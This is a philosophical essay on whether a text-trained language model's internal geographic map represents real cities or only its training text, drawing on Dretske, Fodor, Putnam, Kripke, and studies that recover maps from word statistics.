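In both rows of the table where the cities and the text disagree, the map matches the text. A defender of the argument can say that this settles what the map represents, because when two candidates normally agree, we can choose between them by checking which one the map matches when they disagree. The tests that Barenholtz calls for, in which location and wording conflict, follow the same logic.

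That is a good reason to separate the two causes, but it doesn't establish conclusion 5. In the pill case, we didn't know in advance whether there was a direct effect. With a text-only model, we know from how it was built that there is none, so the result would be zero whether the map represented text or represented cities by way of text.

The defender's rule also gives a strange result one step further along the chain. If we keep the weights fixed and change the training text, the activations for "Madrid" stay the same, because the text affects them only through the weights. By the same rule, the map would be about the weights rather than the text. Similarly, if someone could keep the volume of mercury in a working thermometer fixed while the room warmed up, the reading would stay the same, so by this rule it would be about the mercury rather than the room.

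The defender could reply that the text is a natural place to stop because it is the nearest thing outside the model, whereas the weights are part of the model. That may be true, but the thermometer example shows that the nearest link in a chain isn't always the one that matters, and the text-fixed case gives no reason to think that a model's map can't represent the cities themselves.

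## Whether a model can represent places through text about them

Premise 4 as first stated doesn't exclude the cities, because the internal map would very probably have been different if they had been elsewhere. To reach conclusion 5, a defender of the argument needs a stricter premise:

4*. An internal state represents a fact only if the state would have been different had the fact been different *while whatever carries information about the fact to the system stayed the same*.

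For a text-only model, the carrier is the training text. If the cities moved but the text stayed the same, the map wouldn't change, so by 4* the map doesn't represent where the cities are. The conclusion now follows, but 4* also applies to many things besides language models.

### Sight, photographs and atlases

Suppose someone is looking at a cup on a table, and the cup is moved to the other end while mirrors keep the light entering the person's eye exactly the same. The person still seems to see a cup in the old place. Light is the only route from the cup to the visual system, so moving the cup has no direct effect on that system, just as moving a city has no direct effect on a text-only model. 4* therefore implies that sight never represents where anything is.

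A photograph of the Eiffel Tower fails the same test, since the camera would have recorded the same image if the tower had been elsewhere but the same light had entered the lens. The beliefs of a woman who knows Europe only from an atlas also fail it. If the cities moved but the atlas stayed the same, she would still believe that Madrid is south-west of Paris. Like the reader who believed the false guidebooks, she would then have a false belief about Madrid rather than a true one about her atlas.

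Someone who concludes that the model represents only text could accept all of this and say that sight represents only light and that the woman's beliefs represent only printed pages. But then the conclusion would no longer distinguish language models from people, as most people who draw it intend it to.

### Why a state represents the distant thing

Rejecting 4* leaves open the hard question of why an internal state represents the thing at the far end of the chain of causes leading to it, rather than one of the links. Philosophers call this the distality problem. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, introduces it with a deliberately crude theory on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause a certain mental state, but so do cow-shaped patterns on the retina, and the theory gives no reason to say that the state represents cows rather than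 those patterns.

Biological function alone doesn't solve the problem. A cluster of cells in a toad's midbrain becomes active when a worm is in view. On one prominent theory, this activity is about worms because the toad's visual system has the function of producing it in response to worms. But the system also has the function of producing it in response to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, since that is how toads find worms.

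Neander's solution, one of several Garson compares, relies on an asymmetry: the pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, but not the reverse, so the worm is the content. By the same rule, the map would be about the cities, because the text carries information about them. Schulte objects that this rule can select causes that are too distant. If insects turned red when they ate potassium, and toads hunted only the red ones because they needed potassium, redness would carry information about potassium. The toad's visual state would then be about potassium, which seems wrong for a state produced by looking at a colour. Similarly, the rule might make the map of Europe about the rivers and harbours that led people to build the cities where they did.

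Dretske starts from the fact that an animal can often detect the same thing in more than one way. A kangaroo rat might see a rattlesnake or hear it, and either cue puts the rat in the same internal state. Because both cues produce the state, it is about the snake rather than its look or its sound alone. Nor is the state about "the look or the sound", because a rat that can learn new cues, such as a smell, has no fixed list of them to serve as the content.

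Schulte's solution uses perceptual constancy, the process that makes a tennis ball seem to stay the same size while its image on the retina grows and shrinks. Very different images produce the same state, so no particular image can be its content. The content could still be a long list of images joined by "or", so Schulte adds that it must be the most natural, least list-like cause. Garson thinks Dretske's solution is better, because constancy is only one way for many inputs to lead to one state, and because Schulte's extra condition seems ad hoc.

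Dretske conceded that his solution doesn't cover a creature with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet. This limit need not apply to a text-only model, even though everything reaches it as text, because Dretske also allowed for several signs within a single sense. The corpus contains many signs of where Madrid is, such as train times, weather reports and lists of nearby towns. Training could have put Madrid in the south-west of the map from various combinations of these signs, and the common factor among them is Madrid's location.

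The comparison is inexact because the rat's cues trigger its state each time, whereas the training text shaped the model's weights in the past and the name in the prompt now triggers the activation. The model also stops picking up new cues when training ends. So Dretske's account supports taking the cities as the content but doesn't prove it. Still, all three solutions are meant to explain how a state can represent something beyond the intermediary, which 4* would rule out from the start.

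### How text differs from light

A defender could give up 4* and argue that text is a much worse intermediary than light. One difference is that people correct their perceptions by acting. Someone who misjudges where a cup is will reach for it, miss, and look again. Next-word training includes no correction through action, and Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, counts the lack of sensory inputs and motor outputs among the ways language models differ from human speakers.

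But the woman with the atlas has never checked her beliefs about Europe by going there either. Other people did that for her. Travellers who got lost complained, and publishers corrected the next edition, so the text contains the results of a great deal of action in the world. The model's lack of action is a bigger problem for theories on which a state represents the world only if it has acquired the function of tracking it. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, next-word prediction doesn't look suited to giving a model's states that function, though some philosophers think later training on human ratings can. This objection concerns what the map is for, and it would apply even if the model had received its information directly.

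A second difference is that writers can lie, make things up or write about things that aren't there. Williams sees this as a major obstacle to the suggestion that a model's states track words, which in turn track things. People say "coconut" when there are no coconuts nearby, whereas light reflected off a coconut normally requires one to be present.

This matters less for a map of cities than for detecting coconuts. People can write about Madrid from anywhere, and the map needs only that what they write depends on where Madrid is. Individual mistakes may also matter little. Suppose 1,000 writers each report how far east Madrid is, with independent errors of typically 500 kilometres. The average of their reports will typically be off by 500/√1,000, or about 16 kilometres. If they all copied the same mistaken source, the average would be as far off as that source. A language model doesn't literally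 average reports, but it too is more vulnerable to errors that many writers share. This makes text less reliable than light in some respects, but it can still be a source about cities.

Finally, a person watching the cup will notice when it moves, whereas a trained model is frozen and doesn't update when Madrid changes. That is a good reason not to say that the model perceives Madrid, but its map can still represent the city, as an old photograph can.

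### The octopus

The strongest case for the view that models represent only text comes from a thought experiment that Bender and Koller published in 2020, which Williams retells. This case doesn't depend on 4*. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by underwater telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and builds up a vast memory of which signals occur in which contexts. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the way the other would have.

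When the islander writes about coconuts, the octopus sends a sensible reply. But it has never experienced coconuts and has no way to connect the signals to them. Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't understand the messages and that a model trained only on text is in the same position. Williams adapts this challenge from understanding to representation: a system with access only to symbols and their statistics seems unable to represent what the symbols stand for.

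This also exposes a weakness in the comparison with the woman and her atlas. She has walked around towns and used other maps, so she already knows what it is for one place to be west of another, and her atlas adds facts about new places to that understanding. The octopus starts without it. Millière and Buckner describe an older version of this worry, due to Harnad, that a dictionary explains words only with more words, so someone who knew none to begin with could never learn from it what any of them mean.

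One way to resist the conclusion is to distinguish understanding a word from using a word that refers to something. Mandelkern and Linzen point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller mainly argue that a model can't *learn* the relation between words and things from text. It doesn't follow that the model's words lack that relation.

The other is to question whether the octopus's statistics leave it with nothing but signals. Williams notes that the thought experiment is most persuasive if a state can get its content only through information and causal contact, and that structural correspondence might be another way. Suppose the islanders mostly describe their walks, and the layout of the octopus's memory comes to match the paths and beaches of one island. The octopus still has no idea what a beach is like, but its memory fits that island much better than another, and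 would have been different if the beaches had been arranged differently. It is less obvious that such a memory has nothing to do with the island, though Williams insists that a match alone is not enough for representation.

### Ruyant on models of acceptable text

Ruyant also concludes that language models don't represent the world directly, but he does so by treating them as models in the scientist's sense, like a city map or the equations for a pendulum. He favours the view that what a model represents depends on norms of appropriate use, which its makers or an established practice can set. He argues that resemblance can't settle what a model represents, because an inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. Nor can the user's intentions, because then nobody could use a map wrongly, and someone who tries to get around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing it.

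He then gives three reasons for thinking that the norms for language models concern text. The first is that models process fragments of words (one model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired"), and a fragment of a word doesn't stand for a fragment of a thing. The second is that engineers train them on text. A model trained on data about molecules naturally represents molecules, and anyone who wanted a model of the world would have used data about the world. The third is that their makers call them language models.

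Ruyant thinks a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production. A text must be more than an English sentence to belong to this class. Engineers partly decide what counts as appropriate when they remove low-quality text and insults from the corpus and later train the model to give helpful answers. Ruyant thinks someone who treats a chatbot's answers as direct descriptions of the world is like the visitor to Brussels.

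This view is about what people may properly use a whole model for, and it leaves room for parts of the model to represent other things. Ruyant's first reason applies to the model's input and output fragments. But the internal map consists of activations recorded at the last fragment of a name, by which point the model has had the chance to combine all the name's fragments. The second reason is too strong if it applies to maps in general. A cartographer who draws a distant coast using only sailors' written reports has still drawn a map of the coast.

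Ruyant could answer that people use the cartographer's map to find their way along the coast, and that no such practice exists for a model's activations. That may be right at present, but this answer would make what a map represents depend on how people use it. If navigators began to rely on probes, the same activations would come to represent Europe. Moving the cities has no bearing on this, because the map of Lisbon would then be an inaccurate map of Lisbon, which Ruyant's theory is designed to allow.

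### Twin Earth and the moved cities

The comparison with sight was an objection to 4*. A second objection is to an assumption that makes the thought experiment persuasive, namely that if the internal map is the same in both worlds, it must represent the same thing in both. The obvious candidate is the text, since both worlds share it.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, from 1975, is the standard counterexample. Chalmers's two thinkers, one surrounded by H₂O and the other by XYZ, are a version of it for beings who learn only through language. Putnam's speakers have ordinary senses but live before anyone knew the chemistry of water. People on Earth and Twin Earth have the same beliefs about the clear liquid in their rivers, and both call it "water". Mandelkern and Linzen explain why the word still refers to different things. We can truly say that Twin Earth has no water, only a liquid that looks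 like it, and people there can truly say the same about Earth. The references differ because the two groups were in contact with different liquids when they came to use the word. Externalism is the general view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

So the same internal state can have different content in different surroundings. But the details of the moved-cities case can be specified in two ways, and the content changes in only one of them. The table assumes that externalism applies to the map.

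| World | Activation for "Madrid" | City it is about | Where the map puts that city | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | The same | Madrid | Central Spain | Yes |
| Madrid has always been in Poland; same text | The same | Madrid | Central Spain | No |
| A duplicate Earth with its own cities, laid out like ours; same text | The same | The duplicate's Madrid | The middle of the duplicate's Spain | Yes |

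In the second row, the map is about the same city as in our world but is false, while in the third it is about a different city and is true. The activation is the same in both cases as in our world, but that does not make the map about text.

A critic might say that the map in the second row is an accurate map that is about Warsaw. In that world Madrid and Warsaw have swapped places, so everything people write about the location of "Madrid" is true of Warsaw. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar case, adapted from Saul Kripke. Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. In the same way, "Madrid" can refer to Madrid even when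 the information attached to the name fits Warsaw.

Twin Earth shows that the same internal state can have different contents, so the fact that a model's map stays the same doesn't imply that the map represents only text. But it doesn't show that a language model's states have any content, because for a state to be about Madrid, something has to connect the model to the city.

### Reference through a community of speakers

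One candidate is the community of people who wrote the training text. This idea rests on Kripke's theory of reference, which Cappelen and Dever set out in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). Someone names a thing, other people pick up the name in conversation, and it passes along a chain of speakers. A person at the far end can talk about zebras without having seen one, because the chain that supplied the word "zebra" began with zebras. On this theory, how a neural network processes a symbol does not help determine what the symbol refers to.

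Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models by comparing Luke with some ants. The ants' tracks in the sand happen to spell out the sentence about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything about him, because no history links their tracks to him. Luke's message has such a history. A model trained on the sentence Luke read seems closer to Luke, since its input was also words that people had used to refer to Peano. Reference depends on those histories, whether or not the model has any access to them. On this view, learning only from text doesn't prevent a model from referring to Madrid, because the words in the text already refer to it.

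Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, and the main objection is that belonging requires the right intentions. Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam had a similar requirement. Whether a language model can intend anything is disputed. A very demanding version of the requirement is too strict even for people, since Luke intends to talk about whoever proved incompleteness but still refers to Peano.

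Millière and Buckner describe several replies to the weaker version:

- Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of an intention, because engineers build models to continue the patterns in their training text, and this keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones.
- Pepp drops the requirement, partly because people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on.
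- Lederman and Mahowald compare models to libraries, whose text has meaning because people wrote it.

The last reply gives the least support to the claim that a model's internal map is about cities. A library's books refer to Madrid, but nobody would say that the library itself represents where Madrid is. Lederman and Mahowald also raise a problem for their own account. Models seem able to name things that nobody has named before, such as parts of a picture they have just drawn from keyboard characters, and no chain of earlier speakers can explain that. The problem doesn't arise for Madrid, which already has a name.

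There is a Córdoba in Spain and another in Argentina, and the corpus mixes text from people who use the name for either one. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave some of its words without a definite reference, but they reply that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) objects that the community theory is too permissive. If contact with people's text is enough, a model that learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops would qualify as well as any other. He also imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked "door" to slamming and the other because it has linked "door" to Benny. Both learned from the same text, so the community theory can't explain why the first seems to understand more.

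This seems right as an objection to a theory of understanding, but it is less damaging if the theory only has to explain which city a name stands for. A model with no trace of geography in its activations could still produce the word "Madrid", and the word could still refer to Madrid. The theory doesn't cover where the model places Madrid, or whether it places it anywhere. It also applies directly only to words. Extending it to activations requires assuming that the state a model computes for a name is about whatever the name refers to. That is a natural assumption, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't argue for it.

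### Positions on meaning in language models

Søgaard sorts the literature into five positions and adds a sixth of his own. He distinguishes inferential meaning, which is a matter of relations between pieces of text (for example, buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential meaning, which connects words to things. The last column applies each position to the internal map.

| Position | What a text-trained model has | What the map of Europe would be |
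|---|---|---|
| Form only | No meaning | A pattern learned from the order of words |
| Inferential only | Relations between words | An arrangement of names that is about no places |
| Reference through structure | Words connected to things by a matching layout | About the places whose layout it matches |
| Reference through the community | Words connected to things by the history of their use | About whichever places the names refer to |
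| Reference for chatbots only | Relations between words, until people give feedback | About places in some chatbots, but not in a model trained only on text |
| Structure and community (Søgaard) | Both kinds of connection | About the named places, in the layout it gives them |

Bender and Koller hold the first position, though Søgaard suspects that its supporters would accept the second if pressed. Models are too small to memorise their training text, and they draw correct inferences about sentences they have never seen. Someone who thinks that the map represents text could reasonably hold the second position. It is also compatible with Twin Earth, because the relations between words are the same on both planets, and a supporter can say that a model has only these relations.

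Models trained on different languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by lining up the arrangements, without any example translations. Søgaard's main argument is that this would be impossible if models learned only how words relate to other words. But French and English writers describe the same world, so their texts could share relations between words, and the models could have learned only those. The alignment is strong evidence that the world shapes the arrangements, but weaker evidence about what they represent.

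He finds the chatbots-only position absurd. If a model were already so good that training on human feedback left every weight unchanged, the models before and after training would be identical. Yet the position implies that only the second refers to anything, and likewise for all their copies. This may not trouble an externalist. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one, but only the real one is money, because of where it came from. The difference between Luke and the ants is also one of history.

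The moved cities show how reference through structure differs from reference through the community. When Madrid and Warsaw swap places, the same sites in Europe still have cities on them. If only the layout counts, the best match for the activation of "Madrid" is now Warsaw, which stands where Madrid used to be. All six distances in the earlier example then agree perfectly, and the map accurately shows Europe with Warsaw in the south-west. If the history of the names counts, the activation is still about Madrid, and the map is wrong. A theory based on layout alone therefore can't explain how the map could have the two cities the wrong way round, and a theory based on names alone can't explain why the map has a layout that could be right or wrong.

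That is a reason to combine them, as Søgaard does. He suggests that communicative chains are the more natural way to fix what proper names refer to, and that internal structure is more natural for concepts such as colours. On a combined view, the name determines which city an activation is about, and the activation's position relative to the others determines where the map puts that city. But the activations also match patterns in how people write, and a supporter of the inferential position can say that the model has captured only the layout of those patterns. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat whether a model represents real things or the distribution of words as an open research question that requires evidence about what the model's internal states do.

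## Cases in which sensitivity and representation come apart

Premise 4 makes counterfactual sensitivity necessary for representation. The internal map very probably has this sensitivity in the text-follows case, so if sensitivity were also sufficient, the map would very probably represent geography in that case. Both the necessity claim and the sufficiency claim draw on theories that explain what a state is about by what it carries information about.

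### Dretske's theory of information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information with probabilities. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, there is certainly some petrol in it.

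The link also has to be lawful. If Dretske's room and yours are both at 72°F, the thermometer on his wall carries information only about his room. It would not have read 72 if his room had been colder, but a different temperature in your room would not have changed the reading. Premise 4 relies on nearly the same idea.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 partly because he wants information to survive copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle, and it fails for any lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, two links of 0.91 would each pass, but the whole chain might not. Dretske also points out that someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't thereby know that it is red.

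Applied strictly, this definition excludes nearly everything on the internal map. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a town that the map put in the west was actually in the west 86 per cent of the time, which does not meet the definition. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that other theorists require only that a state raise the probability of a fact. The map does that, since without it the chance that the town was in the west was 50 per cent.

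Neither version helps decide whether the map represents the cities or the text. A perfect map would carry information about both, just as the sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. An imperfect map would raise the probability of facts about both.

### The problem of error

Dretske holds that information cannot be false. A gauge that shows "full" when the tank is empty doesn't carry the information that the tank is full. So if a state meant whatever it carries information about, it could never be wrong. A language model's internal map can be wrong, so its meaning can't be defined this way.

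Suppose activations in one region of the map normally correspond to cities in Spain, but the model also puts the Argentine Córdoba there. If a region represents whatever reliably ends up in it, this one represents places that are "in Spain or the Argentine Córdoba", so we can't say, as we would like to, that the model has misplaced the city. The same argument applies to any error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which Fodor (1984) raised against Dretske in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*.

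Dretske answered that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only the right thing produces it. If something else produces it later, that is an error. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, though this is less of a problem for a language model, whose weights stay fixed after training. His main objection is harder to avoid. If the wrong thing had turned up during the learning period, it would have produced the state then too, so the learner had acquired a link to "the right thing or the wrong thing" all along. Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner, but then the content would depend on the teacher's intentions, which the theory was supposed to do without. A language model has no such teacher for its map. Training corrects its predictions of words, and the map may have had the Argentine city in the wrong place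 throughout.

Another way to allow for error is to consider what a state is for. Cummins, in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, discusses a fuel gauge on a tank full of water. The gauge shows "full" and is wrong, because its function is to indicate fuel. But it can be hard to tell what something's function is. Some marine bacteria in the southern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that lead them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. If someone moves them to the North Atlantic, the magnets lead them up to the surface, where they die. The magnet is wrong if its function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

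The internal map has the same ambiguity in the world where Madrid was always in Poland and the text was always false. The map is wrong if its function is to place cities, but right if its function is to place names where writers place them. We could know everything the map varies with and still not know which function it has.

In that world the map is also wrong about Madrid every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's and Fodor's have trouble with such cases. For example, if objects turned out to have no colours, our colour experiences would all be wrong in the same way. A theory that starts from the normal, correct cases and counts the rest as errors would have no correct cases to start from.

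### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor later proposed a new solution, which Cummins illustrates with mice and shrews. Suppose someone sometimes mistakes shrews for mice, so that both animals cause "mouse" thoughts. Shrews cause them only because they look like mice, so if mice stopped causing the thoughts, shrews would stop too. But if the person learned to tell the animals apart, mice would still cause the thoughts and shrews would not. On Fodor's account, this asymmetry is why the thoughts are about mice.

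The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives three conditions. A state means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause the state;
2. whenever something else causes the state, its doing so depends on Xs' doing so, and not the reverse;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of how the links first arose.

The third condition deals with Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes them salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean food.

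Now let the two candidates be the cities' positions and what the text suggests about them. Because everything reaches the model through text, there are two links that could break:

| Broken link | Do the cities still affect the map? | Does the text still affect the map? |
|---|---|---|
| Cities to text (writers place cities at random) | No | Yes |
| Text to map (the model fails to learn) | No | No |

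The cities can influence the map only if the text does, but the text can influence it even if the cities do not. The cities' link to the map therefore depends on the text's link and not the reverse, so by Fodor's condition the map is about text. This supports conclusion 5 better than 4* did, because philosophers developed the condition to solve a different problem.

But the same reasoning applies to sight. If dogs caused "dog" thoughts only through one pattern on the retina, then by Fodor's condition the thoughts would be about the pattern. Fodor replies, in a passage Boghossian quotes in *Naturalizing Content*, that almost anything can make a suitably informed person think of a cow, even a faint whiff. The nearby causes of the thought therefore form an endless list joined by "or", and a thought can't be about such a list. One could say the same of the countless ways text can indicate where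 Madrid is.

Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge Fodor's reasoning here in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, one difficulty is that if there are many routes, breaking any one leaves the others working, so there may be no link on which all the rest depend. The condition would then assign no content. Fodor's reply may also be weaker for text than for sight, because if co-occurrence statistics account for most of the map, the nearby cause is one measurable property of the corpus rather than an endless list of possibilities.

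Another objection, from Cummins, is that the connection between mice and "mouse" thoughts can break in two places. Mice might stop looking the way they do, or that look might stop causing the thoughts. Fodor gets the asymmetry he wants only by breaking the connection in one place for mice and in the other for shrews. Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, similarly argues that the result depends on which possible world is closest to ours.

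This affects the first row of the table, which supposes that the cities have no influence because writers ignore where they are. That would take a bizarre change in the behaviour of millions of people. A failed training run would be a much smaller departure from our world, and it would also remove the text's influence. If the closest world in which the cities have no influence is one where training fails, then each link depends on the other, neither candidate satisfies the second condition, and the argument for text fails. It would be reasonable to hold the success of training fixed, but the verdict would then depend on a choice about what to hold fixed, as it did in the text-fixed case.

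Fodor's third condition also fits a trained model badly, because his theory is about what triggers a state when it occurs, whereas the cities and the corpus shaped the map during training.

### Tree rings and traces of training

Sensitivity isn't sufficient for representation, because the width of a tree ring can be counterfactually sensitive to rainfall without representing it. In a dry region, a tree grows a wide ring in a wet year and a narrow one in a drought. If a wet year had been dry, that year's ring would have been narrow.

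Tree rings and a farmer's weather diary are both sensitive to rainfall, but only the diary can be wrong about it. If beetles damage a tree and it grows a narrow ring in a wet year, the tree has grown less but hasn't made a mistake about the weather. Fodor concludes that tree rings represent only through the interests of an observer. Cummins makes a similar point about sunburn, which varies with exposure to ultraviolet light but doesn't have the function of indicating it.

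Wide tree rings do mean rain in a looser sense, which philosophers call natural meaning. A patient's spots mean measles in this sense only if the patient has measles, whereas the sentence "the patient has measles" means the same thing even when the patient is healthy. If the internal map can be wrong about Madrid, it must have the kind of meaning the sentence has, but sensitivity guarantees only natural meaning.

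A model's activations carry many traces of its training, much as tree rings carry traces of past weather. A different random seed, or one more copy of some web page in the corpus, would have made the activation for "Madrid" slightly different. But nothing uses the activations to recover these facts, so it would be odd to say that the map represents how many copies of the page there were.

Some traces look more like representations because a researcher can decode them. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. They point out that a probe could do this even if the activations recorded only the moves, provided it had learned the rules and computed the board from the moves. The activations would then vary with the board even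 though the model didn't represent it. For this reason, many theories of representation also require the system to use the internal state that varies with the world.

### The map of an invented country

Other cases seem to involve representation without sensitivity. Suppose a novelist invents a country whose capital is on the north coast and sets ten books there. A model trained on the books arranges the place names to match the invented geography, much as researchers have recovered a rough map of Middle-earth from the word statistics of Tolkien's novels.

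In the books, the capital is on the north coast. If it had been on the south coast, the map would have been different, but only because the novelist would have written something else. No actual coast influenced the books. Fodor remarks that a picture can be of a unicorn, but that nothing can be the effect of something merely possible. If the test requires the place itself to have influenced the map, the map fails, although someone could use it to work out which towns are nearest the capital.

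The text-fixed case is impossible for a fictional place. Its capital can't move while every sentence in the novels stays the same, because only those sentences put it on the north coast. Anyone who thinks models represent only text can fairly point out that the model learned its map of this place the same way it learned its map of Europe. But a reader who mistook the novels for travel books would also learn about both places in the same way, and would still have beliefs about Europe.

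Causal theorists have tried to explain how thoughts can represent things that don't exist. One proposal is that a law could connect unicorns with "unicorn" thoughts even though there are no unicorns. Putnam doubts that this works for witches, because a world with real magic may not make sense. The proposal also doesn't cover the invented capital, because laws are about kinds of thing and the capital is an individual, like Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once wrongly believed in. A more promising proposal is that the thought of a unicorn is built from thoughts of horses and horns, which do exist. The representation of the invented capital could likewise be built from "city", "coast" and "north".

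### A sum that could not have been different

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic, the kind used on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised answers, but later learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by moving along it. It is natural to say that its internal states represent numbers and their sums.

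The network passes the test if its internal states would have been different had 9 + 5 not come to 2 on the clock. But 9 + 5 could not have come to anything else. On Stalnaker and Lewis's method, any claim about what would have followed is true by default, because the supposition is true in no possible world. The network therefore passes, but so does a thermometer with a reading of 20 degrees painted on, since it is just as true by default that the thermometer would have shown something else.

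Dretske's definition gives the opposite result. It requires the fact to have a probability below 1 before the signal arrives, and a mathematical truth always has a probability of 1. So nothing, including a mathematician's brain, can carry the information that 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists usually respond by offering their conditions as sufficient for representation but not necessary. Thoughts about numbers could then get their content in some other way. But premise 4 states a necessary condition, so it claims more than the theories that make it look plausible. A defender could sensibly limit it to facts that could have been otherwise, such as the positions of cities. The mathematical case would then not be an objection to the five-step argument.

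### A belief that no evidence would change

Stubborn people are still a problem for the restricted premise. Suppose a man's grandmother told him that Lisbon is east of Madrid, and he has dismissed every atlas and road sign since. He would have believed this even if Lisbon had been somewhere else, so by premise 4 his belief doesn't represent where Lisbon is. But it is obviously a false belief about where Lisbon is, and it couldn't be one without representing Lisbon's location.

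His stubbornness does show that he doesn't know where Lisbon is. Even if the city had been east of Madrid, he would have been right only by luck. Premise 4 is much more plausible as a condition on knowledge, or on being good evidence, than on what a state is about.

The painted thermometer, the example that made it plausible that representation requires sensitivity, may also represent temperature without being sensitive to it. When the room is at 30 degrees, it is natural to say that the thermometer reads 10 degrees too low, which makes sense only if the reading is about the room's temperature. The reading may therefore have content even though it is useless as evidence.

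A defender could reply that the parts of a belief must be sensitive to the facts, but the whole belief need not be. The man got the name "Lisbon" from people who were in touch with the city, and he uses "east" correctly on other occasions, but he would combine these parts in the same way whatever the facts were. Causal theories often explain the content of simple representations and derive the content of complex thoughts from them. But if only the parts must be sensitive, the map can be about Madrid without changing when Madrid moves. Its parts only need the right connections to the city and to directions, and moving Madrid while keeping the text the same doesn't test whether they have them.

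## How word statistics carry geography, and how much of the map they supply

The internal map can depend on where Madrid is only if what people write also depends on where Madrid is. The causal chain from cities to activations included that dependence as an assumption, with an invented coefficient of 0.8 linking a city's position to the position the text suggests. Psychologists measured the real dependence with simple word counts years before anyone probed Llama-2. More recent work explains how such counts can produce a map and how much of Llama-2's map they could supply.

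### Maps from newspapers and novels

*Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) compared 50 of the largest cities in the United States using samples of mid-1990s articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, each three to five million words long. The method, latent semantic analysis, counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph, then compresses the counts into a list of 300 numbers for each word. Words that occur in similar paragraphs get similar lists, even if they never occur in the same paragraph. Comparing the lists for every pair of cities gave a 50-by-50 table of similarities.

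A procedure called multidimensional scaling then turned the table into a map by arranging 50 points on a plane so that similar cities lay close together, much as one could redraw a country from the table of distances in a road atlas. Unlike a probe, the procedure uses no true coordinates. The researchers used the real map only afterwards, when they shifted, rotated and rescaled the reconstruction to fit it as closely as possible and computed a correlation. The correlation was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

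These maps are rough, since even a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28 per cent of the variation in position. Some of the errors have obvious causes. For example, "New York" and "New Orleans" had a similarity score of 0.88 out of 1, presumably because both names contain "New".

The format of newspapers can't be the whole explanation for the result. Articles often begin with a city and its state, so the word "Tennessee" could link Memphis to Nashville without anyone discussing the two together. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often two city names occur within five words of each other in a varied collection of a trillion words, and found a correlation of 0.32.

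In *Grounding the Ungrounded*, Recchia and Louwerse raised the correlation above 0.6 for all three newspapers by changing the settings, for example by leaving out short articles. They then tried to place the same 50 cities using 1,283 other towns whose true locations they supplied. For each city, they found the towns whose names occurred with it most often relative to chance, dropped any outliers and averaged the positions of the rest. The correlation rose to between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many towns they used. This method also used far more text, but it shows how much a few known locations can add. The counts indicate which places are near each other, and the known locations supply the scale and the compass directions, much as the coordinates used to fit a probe do.

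The pattern also appears in other languages and for cities outside America. In *The Chinese Route Argument*, Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012) obtained a correlation of 0.57 for 48 Chinese cities from a collection of Chinese books on history, philosophy, economics and other subjects, and 0.53 for 50 Middle Eastern cities from Arabic texts. When they paired the cities with positions at random, the average correlation was 0.13.

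Word statistics carry geography even when the places are fictional. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) counted how often city names occur together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. The counts predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. The study also compared people who had read Tolkien's texts with people who had memorised a map. Both groups placed the cities in very similar positions, but the word counts matched the readers' estimates better than the map group's.

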